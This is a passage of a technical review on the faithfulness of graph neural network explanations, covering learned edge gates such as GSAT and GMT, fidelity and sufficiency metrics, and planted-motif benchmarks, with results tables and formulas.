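Raman and colleagues found that systems that recommend films and music were also insensitive to relations. For film recommendations, RippleNet had an AUROC of 97.46% with the true graph, 97.25% with the policy's graph and 91.30% without a graph. Deleting nearly all the edges lowered it to 90.22%, so RippleNet depended on the graph. Rewiring lowered it to 93.42%, which suggests that RippleNet relies on which items are connected but hardly on the relations between them.

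None of this shows that the attention weights misrepresent the computation. MHGRN's weight for a path depends on its relations, so if the model relies on the pattern "AtLocation, then Synonym", a high weight on such a path could accurately reflect that. A reader would be wrong, though, to assume that the model understood something about classrooms. Raman and colleagues altered all the edges at once, so their experiment cannot show whether the high-weighted paths mattered more than the others. Testing that would require altering only the high-weighted paths, altering the same number of low-weighted ones separately, and comparing the effects.

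### What people thought of the paths

Raman and colleagues also asked three people to rate MHGRN's explanations for a sample of 30 questions that the model had answered correctly. Each explanation was the highest-weighted path for an answer choice, and every answer choice was included. The raters judged whether each path made sense (readability) and whether it was relevant to the question and answer (usability), and a majority vote settled each rating. The averages are on a scale from 0 to 1.

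| Graph | CommonsenseQA, readability | CommonsenseQA, usability | OpenBookQA, readability | OpenBookQA, usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True graph | 0.360 | 0.081 | 0.357 | 0.111 |
| Learned policy | 0.353 | 0.115 | 0.199 | 0.100 |

One question was about James, who wanted his cards to be more personal and decided not to print them. With the true graph, the path to the answer was "print, Antonym, handwritten", which the raters found readable and usable. In the policy's graph, the relation was "NotDesires" instead of "Antonym", and the raters found that path neither readable nor usable.

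Such good paths were rare even with the true graph, and Raman and colleagues conclude that people and models process the graph quite differently. The study is too weak to show how differently, partly because the raters agreed little. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.19. The first path about James also has a published usability rating of 2.0, which is either a mistake or an unexplained change of scale.

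The choice of paths also lowered the averages. Four out of five paths for a CommonsenseQA question lead to a wrong answer, and many of these would look irrelevant even if the model worked perfectly. If raters had accepted every path to a correct answer and rejected all the others, usability would have been 0.20 on CommonsenseQA and 0.25 on OpenBookQA. The actual values of about 0.1 are low, but much closer to these figures than to 1. Separate ratings for the paths to the chosen answers would be more informative, since those are the paths a user would normally see.

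## Learned gates that decide which edges the model may use

A self-explainable GNN usually has one score per edge for the whole network. One part of the network, the extractor, gives each edge a gate, which is a number between 0 and 1. The other part, the classifier, multiplies every message by the gate of the edge it travels along, so a gate of 1 leaves the message unchanged and a gate of 0 blocks it. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* writes this design as g(G) = f(q(G)), where q is the extractor, f the classifier and G the graph. Some networks score nodes instead of edges. Gates differ from the attention weights in a GAT, which are separate for each layer and divide a fixed total among a node's neighbours, because gates do not have to add up to a fixed total.

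### Why the design looks faithful

A closed edge cannot pass a message to the classifier, so the open edges appear sufficient for the answer by construction. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* that researchers generally trust such built-in explanations more than post-hoc ones for this reason, although the scores can change when the model runs again on its own explanation.

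In practice, few gates are exactly zero. Suppose a program displays ten edges with gates of 0.95 and leaves out sixty with gates of 0.3. The displayed gates add up to 9.5 and the omitted gates to 18, so a large part of the classifier's input may come from edges the user never sees.

Gates on edges also leave the nodes in place. If the readout adds up all the nodes, the classifier can still count them when every gate is closed, so the atom-counting shortcut in the HIV data would still work.

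The extractor reads the whole graph before it sets the gates, so it could predict the answer from one region and open edges in another. The resulting subgraph would be a degenerate explanation, meaning that it encodes the answer but contains nothing the answer was based on.

### How GSAT trains its gates

The best-known network of this kind is Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT), which Miao, Liu and Li (2022) introduced in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*. For each training graph, it works as follows:

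1. A GNN computes a vector for every node.
2. For each edge, a small network turns the vectors of the two end nodes into a probability p.
3. The program opens the edge with probability p and closes it otherwise.
4. The same GNN runs again on the edges that are open, and a last layer predicts the label.

An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so step 3 uses a smooth approximation called the Gumbel-softmax trick:

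sampled gate = sigmoid( (a + log u − log(1 − u)) / τ )

Here a is the edge's score before the sigmoid that produces p, and u is a random number between 0 and 1. For p = 0.9, a is about 2.2, and the expression in the outer brackets is positive 90% of the time. A small τ then pushes the sampled gate close to 1 or 0.

Miao and colleagues derive the training objective from the information bottleneck, the idea that a good summary keeps what is relevant to the label and as little else as possible. In symbols, the extractor should choose a subgraph S of the graph G that maximizes

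I(S; Y) − β × I(S; G)

Y is the label, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Neither term is practical to compute, so GSAT replaces both with bounds. The usual prediction loss takes the place of the first. For the second, GSAT measures how far each gate's probability diverges from a fixed probability r, which is 0.7 by default:

loss = prediction loss + β × sum over edges of [ p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r)) ]

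With r = 0.7, the expression in square brackets has these values:

| Gate probability p | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.204 |
| 0.5 | 0.087 |
| 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.116 |
| 1 | 0.357 |

The penalty pulls p, the probability that a gate keeps its edge, towards 0.7 for every gate. At that value, the edge is missing at random from 30% of training passes, so the classifier can't rely on it. If the classifier needs the edge, its absence raises the prediction loss, and training pushes p towards 1 until a further increase would add more to the penalty than it removes from the prediction loss.

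An irrelevant edge should end up with a score near 0.7. Closing an edge completely incurs more than three times the penalty of opening it completely, so a score near 0 suggests that the edge was misleading and that hiding it improved the predictions. Displaying every edge that scores above 0.5 would fill the explanation with irrelevant edges. Miao and colleagues recommend ranking the edges and showing those at the top, which avoids this problem but also hides the misleading edges.

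The table describes GSAT's published formula, but Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?* that the released program puts unnormalized scores into the formula instead of probabilities. They found that both versions performed about equally well. They also warn that the penalty is zero when every gate equals r, even though the scores then contain no information about the edges.

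### What the information bottleneck guarantees

Miao and colleagues argue that the extractor and the classifier have to be trained together, because a classifier already trained on whole graphs may perform badly on the partial graphs that a post-hoc method gives it. On Mutag, a dataset of molecules, two post-hoc methods found good explanations in their first five to ten rounds of training, but the explanations then got much worse while the training loss kept falling.

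They also prove that if one subgraph pattern determines the label, that pattern maximizes the information-bottleneck objective for any β between 0 and 1, even when the rest of the graph correlates with the label in the training data. The proof requires the relation between pattern and label to be invertible, meaning that the label also identifies the pattern, apart from random noise. Mutag does not fit this condition well, because its reference explanations for the single label "mutagenic" include two different groups of atoms, NO₂ and NH₂. The proof also applies to the exact objective, while training optimizes an approximation of it.

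### Accuracy and agreement with known motifs

Miao and colleagues tested GSAT mainly with GIN, a standard GNN, as the underlying network. Some of their datasets have a known motif, a part of the graph that determines the label. For these datasets, they reported in 2022 how well the gates agree with the motif, measured as an AUROC in percent, where 50 means random guessing.

| Dataset | Accuracy, GIN | Accuracy, GIN with GSAT | Motif agreement, GSAT | Motif agreement, best other method |
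|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | | | 98.74 | 92.54 |
| Mutag | | | 99.60 | 91.04 |
| MNIST-75sp | 95.74% | 96.24% | 83.36 | 73.10 |
| Graph-SST2 | 82.73% | 82.95% | | |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.5 | 39.87% | 52.74% | 78.45 | 78.15 |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.7 | 39.04% | 49.12% | 74.07 | 77.68 |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.9 | 38.57% | 44.22% | 71.97 | 72.34 |

MNIST-75sp turns handwritten digits into graphs, and Graph-SST2 does the same with sentences that express an opinion. In Spurious-Motif, the label depends on which of three shapes a graph contains. During training, each shape appears on its own type of background graph with probability b, but the backgrounds are random in the test. A network that learned to predict the label from the background will therefore do badly.

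The gates reduced accuracy little or not at all on the ordinary datasets, and they helped GIN handle misleading backgrounds. But with PNA, a more expressive GNN, adding GSAT lowered accuracy from 61.40% to 57.01% at b = 0.9.

High agreement with the motif does not show that the classifier used it. When Miao and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained GIN with GSAT, the gates' agreement with the motif at b = 0.9 rose to 83.59, but accuracy was only 39.74%, where guessing would give 33%. Motif agreement compares the explanation with what ought to determine the label, so it is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

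In a separate comparison at b = 0.5, replacing the random gates with fixed weights equal to p lowered motif agreement from 79.81 to 59.64 and accuracy from 51.86% to 40.34%. This is probably because a fixed weight of, say, 0.7 shrinks a message without hiding it, so later layers can scale it up again. Removing the penalty at b = 0.9 lowered agreement from 71.97 to 66.31 but raised accuracy from 44.22% to 49.84%, a difference about as large as the spread between runs.

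### CAL, SMGNN and DIR

Other self-explainable GNNs use different penalties to keep the explanation small or free of shortcuts:

- **SMGNN** penalizes the average gate, so an edge that does not help the prediction should end up near 0 instead of near r.
- **CAL** trains the part of the graph outside the explanation to give every label the same probability. It also trains the classifier to keep its answer when that part comes from another graph.
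- **DIR** splits the training graphs and joins the selected part of one to the remainder of others. It penalizes selections whose predictive value changes from one combination to the next.

Because of these penalties, the same score means different things in different models. A gate of 0.6 would be high in SMGNN if most edges score near 0, but below the neutral value in GSAT.

SMGNN and GSAT may still favour the same explanations. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* analyses GSAT's penalty and a close relative of SMGNN's under ideal conditions, where the network is always right and every gate is either fully open or at its neutral value. Both then favour the smallest subgraph that would get the same label on its own. In GSAT, each open edge adds log(1/r) to the penalty, or 0.357 for r = 0.7, so the penalty is proportional to the number of open edges. In this ideal case, GSAT therefore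 loses one of the advantages Miao and colleagues claim for it, the absence of a size limit.

The smallest subgraph is a good target when the rule is "the graph contains this shape", but it can be uninformative for other rules. For example, if the graph is a triangle and the rule is "there is at least one edge", a single edge is sufficient for the label but not necessary, because two others remain. A single edge is also the smallest explanation for the rule "every node has an edge", so a user could not tell from it which rule the model follows.

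### Weighted edges and sampled subgraphs

GSAT's derivation treats a gate as the probability that an edge belongs to the subgraph, so the prediction would be an average over many subgraphs sampled with those probabilities. According to Chen and colleagues, GSAT and similar networks instead give the classifier a single graph with the gates as edge weights, which can produce a different prediction.

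They call the average response the subgraph multilinear extension. For a classifier f, it is

F = sum over all subgraphs S of [ f(S) × product of the gates of edges in S × product of (1 − gate) for all other edges ]

"Multilinear" means that F changes along a straight line when one gate changes and the others stay fixed.

Two edges are enough to show the difference. In an invented example, the edge between dog and bone has a gate of 0.8 and the edge between dog and tail has a gate of 0.7. One message travels from dog to bone and back, so it crosses the first edge twice. Another crosses the second edge once. The classifier adds the two, which gives a score of w₁² + w₂ for edge weights w₁ and w₂. There are four possible subgraphs:

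| Edges present | Probability | Score | Probability × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| bone only | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |
| tail only | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 1 | 0.14 |
| both | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 2 | 1.12 |
| **Average response F** | | | **1.50** |

With the gates as weights, the score is 0.8² + 0.7 = 1.34. If the model answers "yes" when the score is above 1.4, the two methods give different answers.

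They also differ in which edge matters more. Deleting the bone edge lowers the average response by 0.80 but the weighted response by 0.64, while deleting the tail edge lowers both by 0.70. A user who reads the gates would rank bone first, but tail has the larger effect in the network that uses weights.

This happens because a message can cross the same edge repeatedly. An edge that is either present or absent contributes 1 or 0 no matter how often a message crosses it, so its average contribution equals its gate. If the gate is used as a weight, it shrinks the message at each crossing, and after k crossings the contribution is the gate to the power of k. With a gate of 0.8 and five crossings, the contribution is 0.33.

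Chen and colleagues conclude that even a GNN without nonlinear functions cannot match the average response if it has more than one layer. Their proof does not fully support this, because it raises each edge's gate to the power of k, as if every message crossed the same edge k times. When a message crosses k different edges, the GNN does match the average, since the gates are independent. The conclusion still holds for ordinary undirected graphs where both directions of an edge share a gate, because a message can go back and forth along an edge and pass the same gate more than once. Nonlinear functions can add further differences. Chen and colleagues measured the gap in GSAT with one to five layers and found that it was smallest with one layer and grew with each added layer.

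Matching the average response would not turn the gates into measures of effect either. Because F is a straight line in each gate, deleting an edge lowers it by

gate × (average response with the edge − average response without it)

The second factor can be zero. For example, if a graph has two copies of the decisive shape, an edge in one copy could have a gate of 1 and no effect. The criticism is therefore strongest against reading a gate as a probability. For a model that runs on weighted edges, the change in the weighted response is the faithful measure of an edge's effect.

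### Counterfactual fidelity

Chen and colleagues propose a measure called counterfactual fidelity, based on the idea that a prediction should change when its explanation changes. Formally, a model has (δ, ε)-counterfactual fidelity if its predictions for any two graphs differ by at least ε × δ whenever the graphs' true label probabilities differ by at least δ.

Nobody can check every pair of graphs, so the practical version disturbs the gates instead:

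1. Run the model normally and record its prediction and the edge scores before the sigmoid.
2. Replace the scores with random ones from a normal distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation.
3. Run the classifier with the new gates and measure how far the predicted probabilities move.
4. Repeat this several times and average over all the graphs.

On BA-2Motifs and Mutag, GSAT's result was two to three times lower than that of a network that averages over 10 or 100 sampled subgraphs. With other measures of distance between predictions, it was up to ten times lower. GSAT's predictions therefore depended less on which edges had high gates. Similarly, shuffling attention weights often barely changed the predictions of Jain and Wallace's text classifiers.

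Any sufficiently accurate model would meet the formal definition, however poor its explanations. Chen and colleagues prove that a network that approximates the multilinear extension well must have high fidelity, but they define a good approximation as predictions close to the true label probabilities, and the proof never uses the gates.

The practical test does involve the gates, but it has other weaknesses. The random scores have the same spread as the originals, so a network with nearly equal gates is disturbed only slightly and will tend to score low on the test. A network that is very sensitive to changes in irrelevant edges will score high. Because the test changes all the gates at once, we also cannot tell from it whether any single edge has the right score.

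### What GMT gained

Their own design, the Graph Multilinear Network (GMT), comes in two versions. One of them, GMT-lin, applies the gates in only one layer, and the first layer worked best. Because no message is multiplied by the same gate twice, the model's response is closer to linear in the gates. However, later layers can pass messages over edges that the gates closed, so part of the original argument for faithfulness no longer holds.

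GMT-sam samples many subgraphs during training and averages the classifier's predictions. Afterwards, Chen and colleagues freeze the extractor and train a new classifier that needs only one pass. They reran GSAT for the comparison, so its figures differ from those given earlier. All results below use GIN.

| Dataset | Motif agreement: GSAT | GMT-lin | GMT-sam | Accuracy: GSAT | GMT-lin | GMT-sam |
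|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-75sp | 80.47 | 82.98 | 86.50 | 96.20% | 96.01% | 96.50% |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.5 | 74.49 | 76.06 | 85.50 | 47.45% | 47.69% | 60.09% |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.7 | 72.95 | 76.50 | 84.67 | 43.57% | 53.11% | 54.34% |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.9 | 65.25 | 80.57 | 73.49 | 45.39% | 46.22% | 55.83% |

GMT-sam improves motif agreement substantially on these datasets, but only slightly on BA-2Motifs and Mutag, where GSAT was already near 100. Sampling makes training slower. On MNIST-75sp, one pass through the training data took 137 seconds with GMT-sam and 41 with GSAT, although the two were about equally fast once trained.

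GMT-sam's accuracy gains came from removing edges outright, though better gates probably made this step possible. At b = 0.5, its original classifier scored 46.85%, slightly below GSAT, and a new classifier on the ordinary weighted graph scored 47.69%. Accuracy reached 60.09% only when Chen and colleagues also removed edges by setting the lowest gates to exactly zero before the new classifier used them. The same step added about 10 points at b = 0.7 and 15 at b = 0.9. The finished model still weights the remaining edges, so it does not compute the average response that motivated the design.

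Chen and colleagues also used GSAT, GMT and another self-explainable model to classify single nodes in five large graphs of papers or researchers. They report sufficiency scores but omit a measure of necessity because it was close to zero for every method. The highlighted edges were apparently not necessary for these predictions, with or without the improved training.

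## Testing a score by removing parts of the graph

The usual way to test an importance score is to remove part of the graph and run the model again. Researchers choose what to remove in several ways, and these can give opposite results for the same explanation.

### Fidelity, sufficiency and necessity

In the formulas below, R is the explanation (usually the highest-scoring edges of a graph G), and p is the probability that the model gives to its original answer. The two standard measures are

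Fid+ = average of [ p(G) − p(G without R) ]

Fid− = average of [ p(G) − p(R alone) ]

Fid+ and Fid− are averages over all the test graphs. If deleting the explanation lowers p from 0.9 to 0.2, that graph contributes 0.7 to Fid+. A high Fid+ suggests that the explanation is necessary for the model's answer, and a low Fid− suggests that it is sufficient. Some researchers use the probability of the correct label instead of p, or record only whether the answer switches between right and wrong.

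Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, proposed gentler versions that cut edges at random:

RFid+ = average of [ p(G) − p(G after removing each edge of R with probability α₁) ]

RFid− = average of [ p(G) − p(R plus each other edge with probability α₂) ]

Setting α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 gives the plain measures. Zheng and colleagues set α₁ to 0.1 and α₂ to 0.9, which keeps about 90% of the edges in the affected part.

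Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, show that all these measures follow one template. Each of them alters part of the graph and averages how far the model's output moves. Azzolin and colleagues convert the averages into scores where higher is better, and combine the two scores with a harmonic mean:

Suf = exp( − average change when the rest of the graph is different )

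Nec = 1 − exp( − average change when the explanation is different )

Faith = 2 × Suf × Nec / (Suf + Nec)

Suf is computed using two kinds of change to the graph. One deletes random edges outside the explanation. The other replaces everything outside the explanation with the corresponding part of another graph from the dataset, and joins the two pieces with random edges. Nec is computed by deleting a fixed number of edges from the explanation, normally 5% of the average number of edges per graph in the dataset.

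The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two scores, so Faith is zero if either one is zero. Faith can't reach 1. If "change" is 1 when the label flips and 0 otherwise, Nec is at most 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, and Faith is at most 0.77, so a Faith score of 0.6 can be a good result. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* uses this definition of "change" but gives 1 as the highest value of Nec, which its formula doesn't allow.

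### One small graph with conflicting scores

Suppose a graph has five edges. Three form a triangle, and the other two form a tail attached to one corner. A model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 if the graph contains the triangle and at least one other edge, and 0.1 otherwise. It might have learned this rule because every triangle in the training data was part of a larger graph. The table compares three possible explanations for the "yes". For the swap, suppose the borrowed part always has at least one edge.

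| Test | Triangle | Triangle and one tail edge | Whole graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fid+ (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fid− (lower is better) | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| RFid+, α₁ = 0.1 (higher is better) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| RFid−, α₂ = 0.9 (lower is better) | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Average change, rest swapped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average change, one explanation edge deleted | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
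| **Faith, using the swap** | **0.71** | **0.62** | **0.55** |
| **Faith, using Fid− instead of the swap** | **0.49** | **0.62** | **0.55** |

The triangle ranks as the best explanation when sufficiency is tested with a swap, and as the worst when it is tested with Fid−. Both results describe the model correctly, because the model needs something besides the triangle, but any other edge is enough. The swap is the better test for finding which part of a typical graph decides the answer. Fid− is the right measure if the model will be given triangles on their own.

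The table also shows that Fid+ and RFid+ each give the triangle and the whole graph nearly the same score. Azzolin and colleagues prove that padding an explanation with irrelevant edges does not change either score. Fid+ deletes the whole explanation at once, so the relevant edges disappear whatever else is in it. RFid+ deletes each edge independently, so a relevant edge has the same chance of disappearing however many irrelevant ones surround it. An older combined score, which *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) calls the characterization score, is the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−. It gives the triangle 0.32 and the whole graph 0.89.

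Deleting a fixed number of edges solves this problem, because the deletions are more likely to miss the relevant edges when an explanation is padded. The number must not depend on the size of the individual graph. Azzolin and colleagues give the example of an explanation with two edges, only one of which matters. If the number of explanation edges deleted is 10% of the graph's total edge count, a graph with 10 edges loses one, which is the relevant edge half the time. A graph with 20 edges loses both, so the same explanation looks more necessary.

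A test of this used GSAT, the network with random gates, on artificial graphs called Motif2. When the explanation grew from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, RFid+ rose slightly, from 18 to 21 on a scale of 100, while Nec with a fixed number of deletions fell from 54 to 34.

### Fragments that look like nothing in the training data

A model trained on whole graphs may behave unpredictably when it receives only a fragment, which researchers call the out-of-distribution problem. Zheng and colleagues give an example from Mutag, where the NO₂ group that explains many of the "mutagenic" labels has only two edges, far fewer than a whole molecule. If the model changes its answer when it receives NO₂ alone, it may have been relying on other atoms, or the input may be too unfamiliar. The same doubt applies to the molecule that remains after deleting NO₂.

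Zheng and colleagues tested how much it matters on datasets where a known motif determines the label. They started from the correct motif and made progressively worse explanations by removing some of its edges and adding others. A good measure should give steadily worse scores as the explanation moves away from the motif. The table shows some of their results, given as the rank correlation between each measure and the number of wrong edges. The ideal correlation is −1 for the first two measures and 1 for the last two. GCN is another standard GNN.

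| Network and dataset | Fid+ | RFid+ | Fid− | RFid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Mutag | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Mutag | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |

The plain measures were unreliable for GCN on Mutag and Tree-Cycles, where the gentler measures were almost perfect. But Zheng and colleagues calculated the correlations separately for each amount of added edges, so the experiment mostly tests whether a measure detects missing motif edges. They acknowledge that their measures, like the plain ones, give the best possible scores to an explanation that contains the whole graph.

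On Tree-Grid, every measure ranked GIN's explanations in the wrong order. Zheng and colleagues suspect that GIN generalized poorly on this task. If so, GIN may not have used the motif at all, and the measures' rankings could be accurate for the model even though they don't match the motif.

Gentle cutting also makes the average change small, because with α₁ = 0.1, both edges of an NO₂ group stay in place 81% of the time. It takes more computation too. Zheng and colleagues ran the model on 50 random samples for each measurement, while the plain version needs only one.

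Other remedies change the model. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) fine-tunes it on graphs with edges removed, so that such graphs are no longer unfamiliar, and then measures how informative the removed edges were. This works well for finding which edges carry information about the label, but it is less suitable for testing faithfulness, because the fine-tuned model can learn to use edges that the original ignored. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which an outside auditor may not have.

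A third approach leaves the model unchanged and replaces the fragments with realistic graphs. *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) trains a second network to generate these graphs. The paper notes that the shift between full graphs and fragments is hard to model, which could make the evaluation less faithful.

Azzolin and colleagues' swap needs no generator because it borrows from real graphs, although the random edges that join the two pieces may still look odd. The swap can also be slow for large graphs. If the other graph's explanation missed a motif for a different label, the borrowed part might contain that motif, and the model's answer could then change even though the explanation under test was good.

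The common remedy is to train a separate evaluator on graphs with random edges missing, and use it to judge the fragments. This works less well for knowledge graphs. *RAW-Explainer* (2025) points out that the explanation for a knowledge graph query is usually a small cluster of facts around particular concepts. Removing edges evenly across the graph doesn't produce clusters like these, so the evaluator isn't trained on the kind of fragment it has to judge.

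### Planted motifs

The other common test compares the importance scores with a known right answer. Researchers generate a random graph, attach a small shape to it, and let the shape determine the label. In BA-2Motifs, which has 1,000 graphs, the shape is either a "house" (a square with a triangle on top) or a ring of five nodes. The test measures how well the scores agree with the shape. GSAT's motif-agreement figures are an example.

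It needs no cutting, so unfamiliar fragments are not an issue. But the planted shape is the reason for the label, and the model may have found a different way to predict it. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, describe several ways in which this makes the comparison unfair. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarizes them as follows:

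- **A default answer.** The model may look for only one of the shapes and give the other label whenever it doesn't find it. No faithful explanation of the second label can then highlight the second shape.
- **Redundant evidence.** Part of a shape may be enough. On BA-2Motifs, for example, the triangle in the roof could distinguish a house from a ring, and a faithful explanation would leave out most of the square.
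- **A trivial match.** Simply highlighting the nearest neighbours may find the shape, so a method can score well without examining the model.
- **A poor model.** If the model predicts badly or its design forces it to process other parts of the graph, the explanation should not match the shape.

If an explanation doesn't match the planted motif, the explanation may be wrong, or it may accurately reflect a model that relied on a shortcut. A match is also ambiguous. The gates in GSAT's fine-tuned version agreed well with the motif even though the model's accuracy was barely above guessing.

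Faber and colleagues still prefer testing against planted explanations to removing parts of the graph, partly because removal can miss evidence when other evidence in the graph can take its place. They designed three artificial datasets to avoid the problems above. None of the explanation methods they tried did well on all three.

Real molecules with known reasons for their labels, such as those in the B-XAIC benchmark (Rymarczyk, 2025), make the task more realistic. The basic ambiguity remains, because a network can predict a molecule's label from features other than the ones that determine it.

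### Built-in explanations compared with random ones

Christiansen and colleagues applied the cutting tests to four self-explainable GNNs. One, GISST, learns edge scores with a penalty that keeps the explanation small. The other three, ProtGNN, PIGNN+P and PIGNN+T (two versions of PIGNN), compare the input with learned prototypes and explain a prediction by showing the parts of the graph that resemble the matching prototypes.

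For every explanation, Christiansen and colleagues also tested a random subgraph of the same size. They trained each network five times on four datasets. Two of these contain real molecules: Mutag, and BBBP, which is about whether compounds pass from the blood into the brain. The other two are BA-2Motifs and BaMS, where the label depends on whether a graph contains exactly two out of three shapes. Their versions of Fid+ and Fid− record how often the answer switches between right and wrong. This selection of results shows how much the scores vary:

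| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | Fid−, explanation | Fid−, random | Fid+, explanation | Fid+, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | PIGNN+P | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| BBBP | GISST | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Mutag | GISST | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| BA-2Motifs | PIGNN+T | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| BA-2Motifs | PIGNN+P | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
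| BaMS | PIGNN+P | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Christiansen and colleagues left out ProtGNN on the two artificial datasets because it predicted poorly there. In the remaining 14 combinations of network and dataset, random subgraphs had at least as good an average as the real explanations three times for sufficiency and seven times for necessity. Many of the differences are small compared with the spread between training runs. The built-in explanations were therefore usually better than chance at preserving the answer, but not clearly better at containing what the answer needed. (The paper's own summary has the two terms the wrong way round.)

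PIGNN+P on BA-2Motifs is the most striking failure. It classified every graph correctly, but deleting its explanation changed whether the answer was right in only 1% of cases, compared with 50% for deleting a random subgraph.

The out-of-distribution problem probably affects some of these figures. If a network gave the same label to every fragment, and the two labels were equally common, about half of its correct answers would become wrong no matter what the fragments contained. The 0.50 for random subgraphs on BA-2Motifs and the four identical values on BaMS both fit this pattern. These numbers may depend more on how PIGNN+P handles fragments than on its explanations.

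The random baseline is still valuable, because without it a reader could easily mistake a poor score for a good one. On BBBP, for instance, GISST's explanations alone left the correctness of the answer unchanged for 71% of the compounds (a Fid− of 0.29), compared with 79% for random subgraphs.

Christiansen and colleagues suggest that explanations from prototypes may be faithful to the prototypes but stop being faithful when the program translates them into nodes and edges. They did not test this.

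### Closing the leaks

Azzolin and colleagues looked for the cause in the design of the networks. They identified four ways in which information from outside the explanation can reach the classifier, and a remedy for each:

- The classifier may receive node vectors that the extractor has already mixed with information from the whole graph. The remedy is to give it the original node features.
- Low gates may still let messages through. The remedy is to set them to exactly zero.
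- The readout may include every node. The remedy is to weight each node by the average gate of its edges.
- Some networks have a virtual node, an extra node that exchanges messages with all the others. The remedy is to remove it.

They applied these remedies to five networks, including GSAT. For each explanation, they tried the top 30%, 60% and 90% of edges and kept the best Faith score, which makes the results look somewhat better. The table gives examples, with all values on a scale of 100. CMNIST contains handwritten digits that appear in new colours in the test.

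| Network and remedy | Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Faith before | Faith after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT, weighted readout | Motif-Size | 90 | 90 | 60 | 65 |
| GSAT, zero gates | Motif2 | 92 | 53 | 61 | 24 |
| RAGE, zero gates | BBBP | 82 | 84 | 33 | 46 |
| LECI, all but original features | CMNIST | 26 | 75 | 48 | 61 |
| CIGA, original features | CMNIST | 23 | 13 | 36 | 49 |

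LECI already used the original features. Weighting the readout was the safest change. It improved Faith in 10 of 15 cases and left it about the same in four, excluding two datasets where the networks scored almost all edges alike. Setting low gates to zero helped RAGE on every dataset but stopped GSAT from learning two of the tasks properly, because an exact zero gives training no useful gradient. CIGA's result shows that an explanation can become more faithful while the model gets worse.

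No combination of remedies produced a network with consistently high scores. One likely reason is that the extractor still takes the whole graph as input. Even if the classifier uses only the explanation, a change outside the explanation can make the extractor select a different one, which may change the answer.

Some networks are supposed to ignore the background, such as the colours in CMNIST. Azzolin and colleagues prove that such a network can select exactly the right motif and still fail to ignore the background if the explanation is not sufficient. Across three networks and three datasets, more faithful and accurate explanations went with a smaller gap in behaviour between old and new backgrounds (a correlation of −0.83). This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from nine data points.

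The networks' ranking can also change. On Motif2 graphs with familiar backgrounds, LECI had a higher Suf than GSAT when the test included swaps (81 against 78), but a lower one with deletions alone (82 against 84). These gaps are about as large as the spread between runs, so the change in first place may be noise. CIGA's rank depended more clearly on the graphs. It was last by a wide margin on familiar backgrounds, with 65, and first on new ones, with 85.

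### The smallest explanation and the most faithful one

Even with a perfect test, the highest-scoring explanation is not always the most useful. Azzolin and colleagues prove this for injective GNNs, which never give two different graphs the same internal representation. Deleting any edge then changes the output at least slightly, so the only perfectly faithful explanation for a whole-graph prediction is the whole graph. That explanation would be the same for every trained network, so it would show nothing about what the network had learned. Faithfulness is therefore useful only when measured by degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg recommended.

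The smallest subgraph that gets the same label on its own is at the other extreme. GSAT's penalty favours this subgraph under ideal conditions. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* calls such a subgraph a trivial explanation and shows that its degree of faithfulness can be zero.

This happens in the earlier example of a triangle and the rule "there is at least one edge". A single edge is sufficient but not necessary, so Suf is exp(0) = 1, Nec is 1 − exp(0) = 0, and their harmonic mean is also zero. The zero means that the highlighted edge was one of several equally good reasons for the answer, not that it was irrelevant.

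Highlighting all three edges gives the highest Faith score, 0.77, if the test deletes the whole explanation. If it deletes only one edge at a time, Nec is zero even when all three edges are highlighted, because two edges always remain.

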